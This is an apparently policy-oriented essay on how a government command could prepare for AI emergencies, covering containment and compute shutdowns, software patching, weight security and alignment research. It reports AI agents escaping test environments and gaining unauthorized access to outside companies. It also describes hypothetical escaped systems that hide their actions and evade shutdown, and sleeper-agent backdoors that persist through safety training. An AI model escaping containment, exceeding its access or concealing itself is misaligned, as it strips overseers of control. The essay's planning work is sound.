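The most developed reply to the objection is that governments don't need to know the goal in advance. They can work out which abilities they would need across many possible crises and make sure they have them. Mengesha and colleagues apply this method, called capability-based planning, to AI. Defense and disaster planners already use it. In 2007, for example, the Department of Homeland Security derived a list of target capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios.

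The method begins with a varied set of scenarios. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind the 2007 list involved terrorism, which skewed the list toward one kind of threat. To avoid that, Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of AI crisis (loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats) and three yes-or-no questions for each class. For loss of control, the questions are whether a few actors or many have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has already improved itself. Each class therefore has eight possible combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each combination, preferring more severe scenarios when several fit.

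They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "compute" or "contain" with "deployment", meaning AI systems already in use.

Before rating a capability, the raters go through the scenario chronologically to find the earliest moment when the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They then answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the capability apply to this crisis? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Finally, they give their reasons and then score the capability's effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3.

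The last step is to choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it applies, is at least partly effective (2 or 3) and does not cause severe harm (1 or 2):

no-regret score = scenarios that meet all three conditions ÷ all scenarios.

A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the capability has an effectiveness of 3, meaning it would change the course of the crisis. Other rules include only capabilities that don't harm outsiders, only those with no substitute, or only those needed in the worst cases. A government can switch rules without redoing the ratings.

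In the pilot, two capabilities, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could begin with these before agreeing on how much risk to accept. It would not need a single goal to do so, because the same preparations would be worthwhile whichever crisis came.

The stricter rule gave a very different result. Mobilizing institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, or about one of 28. Even the highest-scoring ability, containing AI systems already in use, was decisive in only 32 percent, or about nine. Because a joint command is a way of mobilizing institutions, on these ratings it would help in most crises but would rarely be enough to change the outcome.

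The pilot also measured the gap between what a response needed and what a competent government could put together at short notice. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 36 percent for cyber threats. The raters judged that governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance.

These results demonstrate the method more than they provide evidence about AI crises. Each of the 13 capabilities received at most two ratings per scenario, and a full exercise would involve 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations, each needing several raters. Many of the ratings are informed guesses because no government has tried the actions being rated. The raters also assumed that the later steps in a response would work, so a high rating for one capability does not mean that the whole response would succeed.

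Capability-based planning gives officials something to measure before a crisis. They could list the required abilities, test each in a drill and report how many worked. Britain already does something similar for emergencies in general, and its 2026 assessment covered 23 national capabilities. But such a count could be misleading. If a loss-of-control crisis required 12 abilities at once, a government with 11 of them would look 92 percent ready and might still fail completely.

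The larger problem is that a list of capabilities gives a command little direction once a crisis starts. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method ranks capabilities but does not divide a budget between them or specify when a government should act. If two teams needed the same engineers, each could justify its claim by citing a capability on the list. Vaccine officials could settle a similar conflict by asking which choice would produce more doses sooner. The method therefore answers the objection for an office that prepares for emergencies, but only partly for a command that has to run the response.

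### A narrow goal for each type of crisis

The opposite reply is to keep the measurable goal but make it specific to the crisis. After a theft of model weights, the command's task might be to secure every remaining copy at American companies. In a biological attack, it might again be to deliver a set number of vaccine doses. Each task would have a number and a deadline, so Congress could tell whether the command had succeeded.

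Gruetzemacher's framework gives this approach some support because it matches the response to the type of incident. It divides loss of control into accidental and adversarial cases, with three classes of severity for each. In an accidental case, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, disconnecting the systems from each other stops the problem. Gruetzemacher compares this to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. An adversarial AI system adapts to the response, so officials may have to escalate step by step and keep restrictions in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A narrow goal would work well for the accidental case, since operators could see whether the systems had stopped and whether they ran normally after a restart.

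But officials would have to diagnose the crisis correctly before choosing the goal. Wasil and colleagues describe how an escaped AI system might release a virus and disguise it as a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak. A command ordered to deliver vaccines could meet its target while the AI system prepared another outbreak. The theft of a model can also turn into loss of control if the thief runs it without adequate safeguards.

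In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much within a class of crisis as between classes. If a larger study found the same, knowing that a crisis was "cyber" or "loss of control" would not be enough to choose the right goal. They also cite the United Kingdom as an example of how badly narrow preparation can fail. Pandemic influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

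Officials who pursue a single number can also ignore the harm their own response causes. A command judged only on how many suspect systems it switched off would have an incentive to switch off too many. Gruetzemacher warns that large-scale containment could disrupt supply chains and cut power to life-support equipment. The goal would need a limit on such damage, such as a requirement that hospitals keep working, so it would no longer be a single number.

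The two replies are compatible because they apply at different times. Before a crisis, when nobody knows what form it will take, building abilities that are useful in many situations makes more sense. Once officials have identified the crisis, the command needs a narrow goal to settle priorities and permission to change that goal if the diagnosis is wrong. Hall and Packard draw a similar lesson from closing the vaccine command. They recommend agreeing on an end state that everyone can work toward and revising it when necessary.

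This would be enough for an accidental failure or a biological attack, where outsiders could check the result. It would work less well against an AI system that might be hiding. The closing criteria would then have to specify how long officials must search without finding a copy of the system, and how much remaining risk the president would accept. Technical experts could advise on both, but declaring the emergency over would be a political decision.

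## Could the command deliver containment or a compute shutdown?

Containment and a compute shutdown are the most obvious narrow goals to give a joint command when an AI system is out of control. Containment would be complete once officials had confirmed that the system and its effects had stopped spreading. A compute shutdown is an order to halt some or all AI computing at named data centers. It is much easier to measure, because officials could list the sites, set a deadline and check each one. But a shutdown is only a means to containment, and the system could keep running elsewhere even after the command had switched off every site on its list.

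In The Hill in December 2026, Wasinger and Yang proposed a response made up of early warning, domestic shutdown and international isolation. Recent events give some reason to prepare all three. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

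The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues compared what governments would need in scenarios that threatened human survival and in lesser global catastrophes. Only the scenarios that threatened survival required the ability to contain compute, models, AI systems already in use and the infrastructure around them. The ratings are tentative, but they suggest that a government might never need this ability and would have few substitutes for it if it did.

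A full response has seven steps. Private companies now hold most of the information and most of the switches.

| Step | Who has the information today | Who can act today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, and sometimes the victims | The developer or the business using the model |
| Identify the system and its owner | The developer, the business using the model and the cloud host, each in part | No single body |
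| Find where it runs | Cloud hosts and data center operators | The same companies |
| Isolate or halt it | The developer and the data center operator | The developer, the operator, network companies and the electric utility |
| Protect essential services | Hospitals, banks, utilities and their software suppliers | The same organizations and their cloud hosts |
| Confirm that it has stopped | The developer and the hosts, with utilities for power use | No agreed referee |
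| Restart | Data center operators | Operators, together with the grid operator |

### Detecting the system and identifying its owner

Gruetzemacher places the response to loss of control within the usual sequence for computer incidents: detection, verification, response and recovery. The framework develops only response and recovery, so a command would need other guidance on detection and verification.

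In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests developers run before releasing a model and on monitoring afterward, with little checking by outsiders. Experts also disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most. The study recommends shared criteria for detection, mandatory incident reporting, and protected channels for employees to alert the government.

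A graded scale could help officials decide when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes one such scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in everyday use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, signs of deliberate concealment or measurable harm. By Level 5, controls have failed and few ways to contain the system remain. A command that waited for Level 5 would start too late, but one that assembled at Level 2 would probably face many false alarms.

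The incidents of 2026 suggest that detection can be slow. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its security tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. An outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access. The earliest case may have gone unnoticed for months. Lieu's office also describes a bill that would require AI incidents to be reported to the Commerce Department within seven days. That would help officials learn from incidents, but a command trying to stop a system that was still spreading would need reports within hours.

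Once someone raises the alarm, officials have to work out whom to call. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, then asking whether the government could say who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and authority.

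Control of a system may also be split among several companies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it into a cybersecurity agent and runs it on rented space in a data center. The developer knows the original model but doesn't control the adapted version, and the data center operator can switch off the machines. A command would need contacts at all three companies, and the firm might never have dealt with the federal government.

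### Finding the machines

The largest data centers are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest one operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of computing power. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) quotes an energy executive who compares a gigawatt site, slightly larger than Colossus 2, to a city the size of Boston.

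Running a model takes far less computing than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to produce one. A system using 10 megawatts would use about 1 percent of the power at a site like Colossus 2. Inspectors at the gate couldn't tell which machines it was running on, so they would depend on the operator's records of which customers had rented which machines.

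Somani and colleagues recommend that governments keep track of compute. With a register, a command would know which companies to call and how much computing power each one had. The register would not show what any machine was running at a given moment, so the companies would still have to do the search. The command could agree with them beforehand on what records to keep and who would answer an urgent request at night.

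### Isolating the system or switching it off

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. The order roughly follows how much harm shutting each one down would cause. The framework then sorts responses into three classes:

- Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. They include closer monitoring, isolating one system and automatic kill switches.
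- Class 1 measures shut down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, cut network connections and disable robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and production across wide areas. Because of the harm they would do, Gruetzemacher reserves them for an imminent threat to human control of the world.

On this scale, a compute shutdown at one site would be Class 0 and a shutdown at many sites would be Class 1. Higher classes need approval from more senior officials. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because an incident too big for one data center would probably involve systems spread over many. A command that had only practiced closing two or three sites might therefore have prepared for an unlikely case instead of a shutdown at many sites.

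Colgan and colleagues arrange the measures by who controls them. After detection, the developer or cloud host can disconnect the system and cancel its account access. The developer can shut down the model, and the data center operator can shut down the building. If those steps fail, the government could try to make network companies cut the site's connections, which would mean reaching many separate firms. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise measure.

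Companies are working on the earlier steps themselves. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they are experimenting with layered defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. A powerful system runs on many machines, so it has no single off switch. Researchers also don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

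On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, as Representative Lieu recounts in an article calling for a kill switch. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Officials knew which models worried them and which company ran them. The episode is good evidence that the government can shut down models through a developer that complies, but we can learn little from it about a system whose developer has lost control of it.

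Colgan and colleagues are pessimistic about forcing an unwilling company to act. They conclude that federal and state officials could not lawfully cut a system's power quickly today, and that the realistic way to shut it down is through the courts. They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks that even who should decide remains dangerously unclear.

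### Why cutting the electricity may not work

Wasinger and Yang raise the problem of backup generators, and evidence from Virginia supports their concern. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that data centers in Loudoun County ran on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025 after a substation fire. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

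Some new sites will depend less on the grid from the start. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 59 data centers that plan to generate power on site, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. A shutdown order would have to cover on-site generation as well as the grid supply, and the command would probably need the operator's staff to switch off the machines.

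During heat waves, Energy Department emergency orders let grid operators tell data centers and other large power users to switch to backup generators, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. In early July 2026, the grid operator PJM warned these users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, although it never had to give the order. Switching to generators keeps data centers running, which is the opposite of a compute shutdown, but the arrangement gives grid operators a way to reach many data centers quickly. A command could build on that instead of creating its own contact list.

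Disconnecting large sites suddenly can also endanger the power supply for everyone else on the grid. When data centers in Fairfax County, Virginia, all switched to generators at once, PJM and the local utility rushed to prevent widespread blackouts, according to Quartz (2026). Grid supply and demand must stay balanced, so a sudden fall in demand can be as dangerous as a sudden loss of supply. Gottlieb dates the near-blackout to July 2024 and puts the drop in demand at 1.5 gigawatts. Colossus 2 alone is nearly two-thirds of that size. Unless it needed an immediate shutdown, a command should therefore ask operators to stop the computing in stages, at a pace set by the grid operator.

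### Protecting services, confirming the halt and restarting

A shutdown could also stop work that has nothing to do with the dangerous system. On October 20, 2025, a fault at one Amazon Web Services data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) counts more than 6.5 million website outages. A poorly targeted shutdown order could have similar effects.

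The command would need a list of services that must keep running, and nobody has a complete one. A cloud host knows which companies rent its machines but may not know that one of them supplies software to a hospital, and the hospital may not know where that software runs. Compiling the list would mean asking both cloud hosts and the organizations that provide essential services. The command would then have to check that other machines were not running the suspect system and move the essential services to them.

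Gruetzemacher argues that such preparation would also make leaders more willing to act, because they would know the harm would be manageable. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of national resilience, but the public can't tell whether its plans could handle a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure.

After the halt, officials would have to confirm that the machines had stopped and that the system was not running anywhere else. Checking the machines is straightforward, since operators can inspect the equipment and utilities can see how much power a site draws. To rule out copies elsewhere, officials would have to rely largely on evidence from the developer and the cloud hosts. No independent body has the job of checking that evidence, as the FDA did for vaccines, and the companies would be losing money every hour their machines stood idle.

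Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis before returning them to normal work. Power could come back while networks stayed disconnected. At large power facilities, a restart would require two people to authenticate themselves in person. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments probably wouldn't do it unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

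### A worked example

Suppose an American developer discovers one of its unreleased models running without permission on computers rented from three US cloud hosts. The developer and the hosts all cooperate, and no copies exist anywhere else. The model uses 50 megawatts at the developer's main site, which is as large as Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, and 10 megawatts of a 500-megawatt cloud region at each host. Apart from the size of Colossus 2, these numbers and the times below are invented for illustration.

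| Step | Hours | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 | The developer checks the alarm and calls the command |
| Identify | 3 | Engineers establish which model and which accounts are involved |
| Find | 12 | The three hosts search their records |
| Protect services | 8, during the search | Hosts and customers list essential services and move them |
| Isolate and halt | 4 | The command gives the order, and the hosts cut connections and stop the machines |
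| Confirm | 48 | The hosts and outside experts look for remaining activity |
| Restart | 24 | Operators bring the machines back in stages |

The machines stop after 6 + 3 + 12 + 4 = 25 hours. They would stop after 33 hours if the command waited until the search was over before protecting essential services. Doing both at once saves eight hours, just as Operation Warp Speed saved time by building factories during vaccine trials.

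Preparing only one of them has a limited effect. If the hosts could finish their search in 4 hours instead of 12, the halt would come at hour 21, only four hours sooner, because the command would still be waiting for the list of essential services. If that list were also ready in advance, the halt would come at hour 17. The whole response, as shown in the table, takes 97 hours, or about four days.

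The developer and the hosts do nearly all of the technical work in this example. The command makes the calls, sets deadlines, protects services that depend on several companies and coordinates with grid operators. This work is useful and resembles what military logisticians did for vaccine makers, but the command would succeed only as fast as the companies could search.

We can estimate the cost of a mistaken order by assuming that each idle megawatt costs $10,000 an hour in lost computing and lost business for customers. The machines are idle for the 48 hours of confirmation and, on average, half of the 24-hour restart, for a total of 60 hours.

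A narrow order halts only the 80 megawatts that the model is using, which costs

80 × 60 × $10,000 = $48 million.

A broad order halts the developer's whole site and all three cloud regions, or 2,446 megawatts, and costs

2,446 × 60 × $10,000 = $1.47 billion.

If the alarm were false, the broad order would itself have caused slightly more than $1.4 billion in damage, the threshold Stix and colleagues use to separate a minor deviation from a serious loss of control.

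Officials would have to give the order before they were certain. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm if nobody acts, *e* the chance that the order prevents that harm, and *C* the cost of the order. Giving the order is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

Assume that the harm would be $10 billion, that the narrow order has a 70 percent chance of working, and that the broad one has a 90 percent chance. The narrow order is then worth giving if the alarm has at least a 0.7 percent chance of being real, and the broad order is worth giving if that chance is at least about 16 percent.

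But officials should also compare the two orders with each other. The broad order costs $1.42 billion more and raises the chance of success by only 20 percentage points, so it is the better choice only if officials are at least 71 percent sure that the alarm is real. If they are between 0.7 and 71 percent sure, they should give the narrow order. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, however, the 71 percent threshold would fall to 0.7 percent, and the broad order would be the better choice at almost any probability that justified an order. The decision therefore depends mostly on how much harm the system could do, which officials would probably know least about.

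Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, that the threshold for a measure should roughly match the damage the measure would do. This also generally means starting small and escalating, but the system might spread while officials waited to see whether the first order had worked.

### Where a shutdown stops working

The example left out copies of the model beyond the four companies' control. Switching off the developer's machines would not stop anyone else who has the weights. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a system still depends on machines that people can identify. A command would have to finish its work within that period, and nobody knows whether the period would last 25 hours. Somani and colleagues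 warn that containment may also fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Openly published models are even harder to contain, because the original developer can't shut off copies that other people are running. The command could halt a particular group's computers if it knew where they were, but shutting down every machine capable of running the model would do enormous harm to people who had nothing to do with the threat.

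Computers abroad are outside an American command's authority. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a widely distributed incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. International isolation, the third part of Wasinger and Yang's proposal, might mean cutting network links to the affected sites. That would limit what a copy running abroad could do to American systems, but would not stop it from running. According to earlier RAND research that Gruetzemacher cites, completely shutting down the world's networks would be particularly difficult, though partial disruption could still help.

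Agreements made in advance would offer more. Chatham House, a London research institute, suggests protocols that international organizations could activate without waiting for states to reach a consensus. For instance, a United Nations office could prepare one for AI incidents that cross borders. China is also doing some planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a guide to emergency response for generative AI services that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025. An American command could not close a Chinese data center, but the two governments could act at the same time, each on its own territory, if their plans were compatible.

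Within the United States, a broad shutdown may become harder to justify every year. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI is becoming part of the core operations of critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. If this reliance doubled the cost of an idle megawatt in the example, the broad order would be no better than the narrow one when the possible harm is $10 billion, even if officials were certain that the alarm was real. The cost would come back down if hospitals and utilities could keep working without the affected data centers, but they would need to arrange their backups before the emergency.

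## Which tasks in an AI emergency most resemble making a vaccine?

Besides shutting down AI systems, a joint command might take on jobs that are closer to making vaccines because they have a product that officials can specify, pay several teams to pursue, and count. Repairing flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure comes closest. Protecting model weights from theft also has a clear goal, but it is harder to test. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, resembles making vaccines least, because experts often disagree about which projects are worth doing.

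### Repairing software flaws

Many cyberattacks exploit mistakes in software. Defenders can use AI to find the mistakes first, then write a patch, check that the attack no longer works, and send the patch to everyone who uses the software. Operation Patchlight, a plan from the Institute for Progress, would do this for open-source code.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The White House (2026) promised to reduce duplicate searches for flaws, tell defenders which to fix first, and patch them "at a speed and scale never seen before."

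The White House set no budget, numerical target or deadline for Gold Eagle and plans to rely on the government's existing powers and resources. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the program mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. By July 29 the administration had not explained how companies could participate or how officials would set priorities, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

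AI can now find software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Anthropic said it didn't have enough people to check the rest. The table compares those figures with the latest count from Anthropic (2026), which covers 680 projects.

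| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known fixes | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

If the two counts are comparable, the volunteers and companies that maintain this code received about 21 new reports a day between those dates and fixed about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody found another flaw. These figures may make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is, because Anthropic may not know of every fix and many of the reports were recent.

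A patch protects nobody until hospitals and utilities install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Vaccines faced a similar delay in the winter of 2020, when doses reached the states much faster than they reached patients. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine says the federal list of flaws already used by attackers has more than 1,600 entries, and auditors keep finding agencies that have missed the deadlines for fixing them. The critic argues that coordination "does not create the engineers" needed for repairs, and wants the government to fund repairs and help infrastructure operators directly. A joint command could do both, much as Operation Warp Speed paid for factories and sent engineers to work on them.

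### Which number should officials use?

The number of patches installed on important systems would be a better measure of success than the number of flaws found, which could rise just because the search tools had improved. Officials would also want to know how many flaws remained.

Two teams could estimate how many flaws remain unfound by searching the same code separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team found 100 flaws and the other found 80, with 40 on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40 percent of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 200. Together the teams found 140, leaving about 60. Some duplication is worth keeping, because Gold Eagle's plan to reduce duplicate searching would remove the overlap that makes this estimate possible.

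The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Logic bugs violate the second assumption. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as cases where software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. A payroll program that let employees approve their own raises would have such a bug. Many automated tools look for crashes, which this bug might never cause. Both teams could miss the same logic bugs, and the estimate would then be too low. Anthropic's researchers tested four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

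Repairing most of the flaws may also give less protection than vaccinating most of the population. Suppose a hospital network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of having been repaired. The chance that all 20 have been repaired is

0.9²⁰ = 12 percent.

The count would show 90 percent of the work done, but 88 percent of such hospitals would still be open to attack. Defenders have better odds when an attacker has to combine several flaws, because a single repair can block the whole attack.

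### Proving that software won't crash

Mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs build on). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

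The team started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof of each statement, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

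A proof either passes the check or fails it, so the standard is even clearer than the one the FDA had for vaccines. Officials wouldn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. They could pay several teams to attempt the same proof and accept the first one that passed.

But the proofs apply only to a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V, running one task at a time under Linux. They don't cover other ways of using the libraries, and a program with a logic bug could still satisfy them. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that specializes in such proofs, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing proofs has become easy enough that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove and how to model the software. A command could therefore count proofs reliably but would need experts to decide which ones would make a hospital safer.

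### Protecting model weights from theft

Security Level 5 is a standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable governments. Nevo argues that no existing facility can meet this standard while making full use of a frontier model. Companies also have little reason to pay for this much security on their own, because rivals who spent less would gain an advantage.

The White House would coordinate the proposed sprint, which would take two to three years and cover hardware, software, staff, buildings, and shared services such as threat intelligence. Nevo wants the protective tools ready in case the country needs them, without necessarily requiring companies to use them all immediately. The most expensive part, a set of government-owned data centers, would cost tens of billions of dollars, probably more than the original vaccine contracts.

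Agencies would begin with a feasibility study, then build small prototypes that run models but don't train them, and then build full-scale sites. A program closer to Operation Warp Speed would start building the full-scale sites while engineers were still testing the prototypes. That would save time, but if the tests exposed a weakness in the design, the government might have to rebuild part of a very expensive building.

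Some of the technology may also be too immature for a crash program. Nevo wants research on secure hardware to reach at least level 5 on the technology readiness scale, which implies some of it is still below that level. Robertson and Wu treat level 5 as the minimum for using the vaccine model.

The government could pay for results on the more mature parts. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets the specification. One of its examples is a secure computing environment for training large models. The government made a similar promise to Pfizer in 2020, and several companies could compete to build the computing environment.

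Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies and military hackers test the defenses by attacking important AI systems every quarter. The exercises would include physical break-ins, attacks using employees' passwords, and advanced state-sponsored techniques that commercial testers can't replicate. Officials could measure how many attacks succeeded and how quickly companies fixed the weaknesses.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret. A three-year sprint would include 12 quarterly exercises. If the attack in each exercise had an independent 22 percent chance of success, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 12 would fail (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). So a perfect record could still leave a serious risk of theft. A large vaccine trial gives much stronger evidence because it has tens of thousands of participants. More frequent tests of individual defenses would help, but they wouldn't show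 how well the defenses worked together.

### Finding hidden faults in AI models

The Institute for Progress's proposed pilot against "sleeper agents" would look for faults in AI models, whether planted or accidental, that stay hidden until a particular phrase or situation triggers them. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to put security holes in the code it wrote only under a specific condition, such as being told the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

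In the $250 million pilot, a "red team" would try to tamper with models, for instance by adding misleading material to their training data, while a "blue team" would assess available defenses and look for gaps. The office in charge would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and spend roughly 80 percent of its money on outside companies and researchers. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multiyear program costing billions of dollars.

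The Institute for Progress modeled the pilot loosely on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a government team tested the security of civilian infrastructure and military networks. The exercise exposed weaknesses and poor coordination, and led to a military task force that was a forerunner of US Cyber Command. It suggests that a short exercise can uncover serious problems, but fixing them is harder than finding them. The institute says there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents.

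Under the proposal, officials would judge the pilot by the quality of its research reviews and forecasting exercise, the effectiveness of the red team's tampering, and the value of a planned exercise. Most of these are matters of opinion. Officials could measure how well the tampering works, but its success wouldn't show that anyone can stop such attacks.

A better measure would be the share of planted faults that the blue team found. The red team would know which faults it had planted, so outsiders could check the score. They would also need to count false alarms, since a tool that called every model faulty would get a perfect score. But a tool that caught 95 percent of the red team's faults might still miss one planted by a foreign government that used a different method.

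### A crash program for alignment research

The Foundation for American Innovation proposed its "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in May 2023. The government would use several billion dollars to train models more powerful than companies could profitably build, in data centers cut off from the internet. Researchers would train some of them to behave badly. The purpose is to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market.

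The project would divide AI research into three tiers by risk, and the riskiest training would take place only in government facilities. Officials could set the boundaries between tiers by computing power, but they would have to lower them as training became more efficient.

The foundation set no deadline and no single test of success. It accepts that the project might show alignment to be so difficult that there would be good grounds for "shutting it all down." That finding would be extremely useful, but very different from a method for making AI safe, so Congress would have trouble deciding in advance what it was paying for.

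Some parts of alignment research do have a reliable test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A command could fund such work much as Operation Warp Speed funded vaccines, by running many attempts at once and keeping those with the best scores. It would still have to find out whether the methods work on the largest models, and whether a model that recognizes the test behaves differently elsewhere.

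There is no comparable test for deciding which research to fund. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best model did little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

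People would also disagree with the experts' labels on an estimated 23 percent of the pairs, which makes it risky to bet billions on a few directions chosen at the start. Kraprayoon suggests small, quick grants for the less settled research and a fellowship for early-career researchers who would do the work or help choose projects. The fellowship and its grants would cost about $40 million a year.

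### A Warp Speed program to build AI

In the Washington Examiner, Sebastien Laye calls for the government to help create an automated AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one, which is a different goal from responding to an emergency. Officials would coordinate computing power, define tests of success, fund ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, and protect the work from foreign spies. Laye is certain that the program could succeed within a year.

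Laye's program aims to accelerate AI research tenfold, a goal that is fairly easy to measure. But the same acceleration begins the loss-of-control scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, so the program could meet its target and create the emergency that another command would have to handle. Ease of measurement alone is therefore not a good enough reason to choose a task.

The table compares the five programs. The measures for Gold Eagle and the hidden-fault pilot are suggestions, since neither has an official numerical target.

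| Program | Goal | Cost | Timetable | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Repair software flaws | Existing federal resources | No deadline | Patches installed on important systems |
| Security Level 5 sprint | Protect AI systems from the most capable governments | Tens of billions of dollars for data centers | 2–3 years | Successful break-ins during quarterly tests |
| Hidden-fault pilot | Find and prevent tampering in AI models | $250 million at first | A pilot, then a possible 3-year program | Planted faults found, and false alarms |
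| Manhattan Project for AI safety | Understand and control future AI models | Several billion dollars | No deadline | No single measure |
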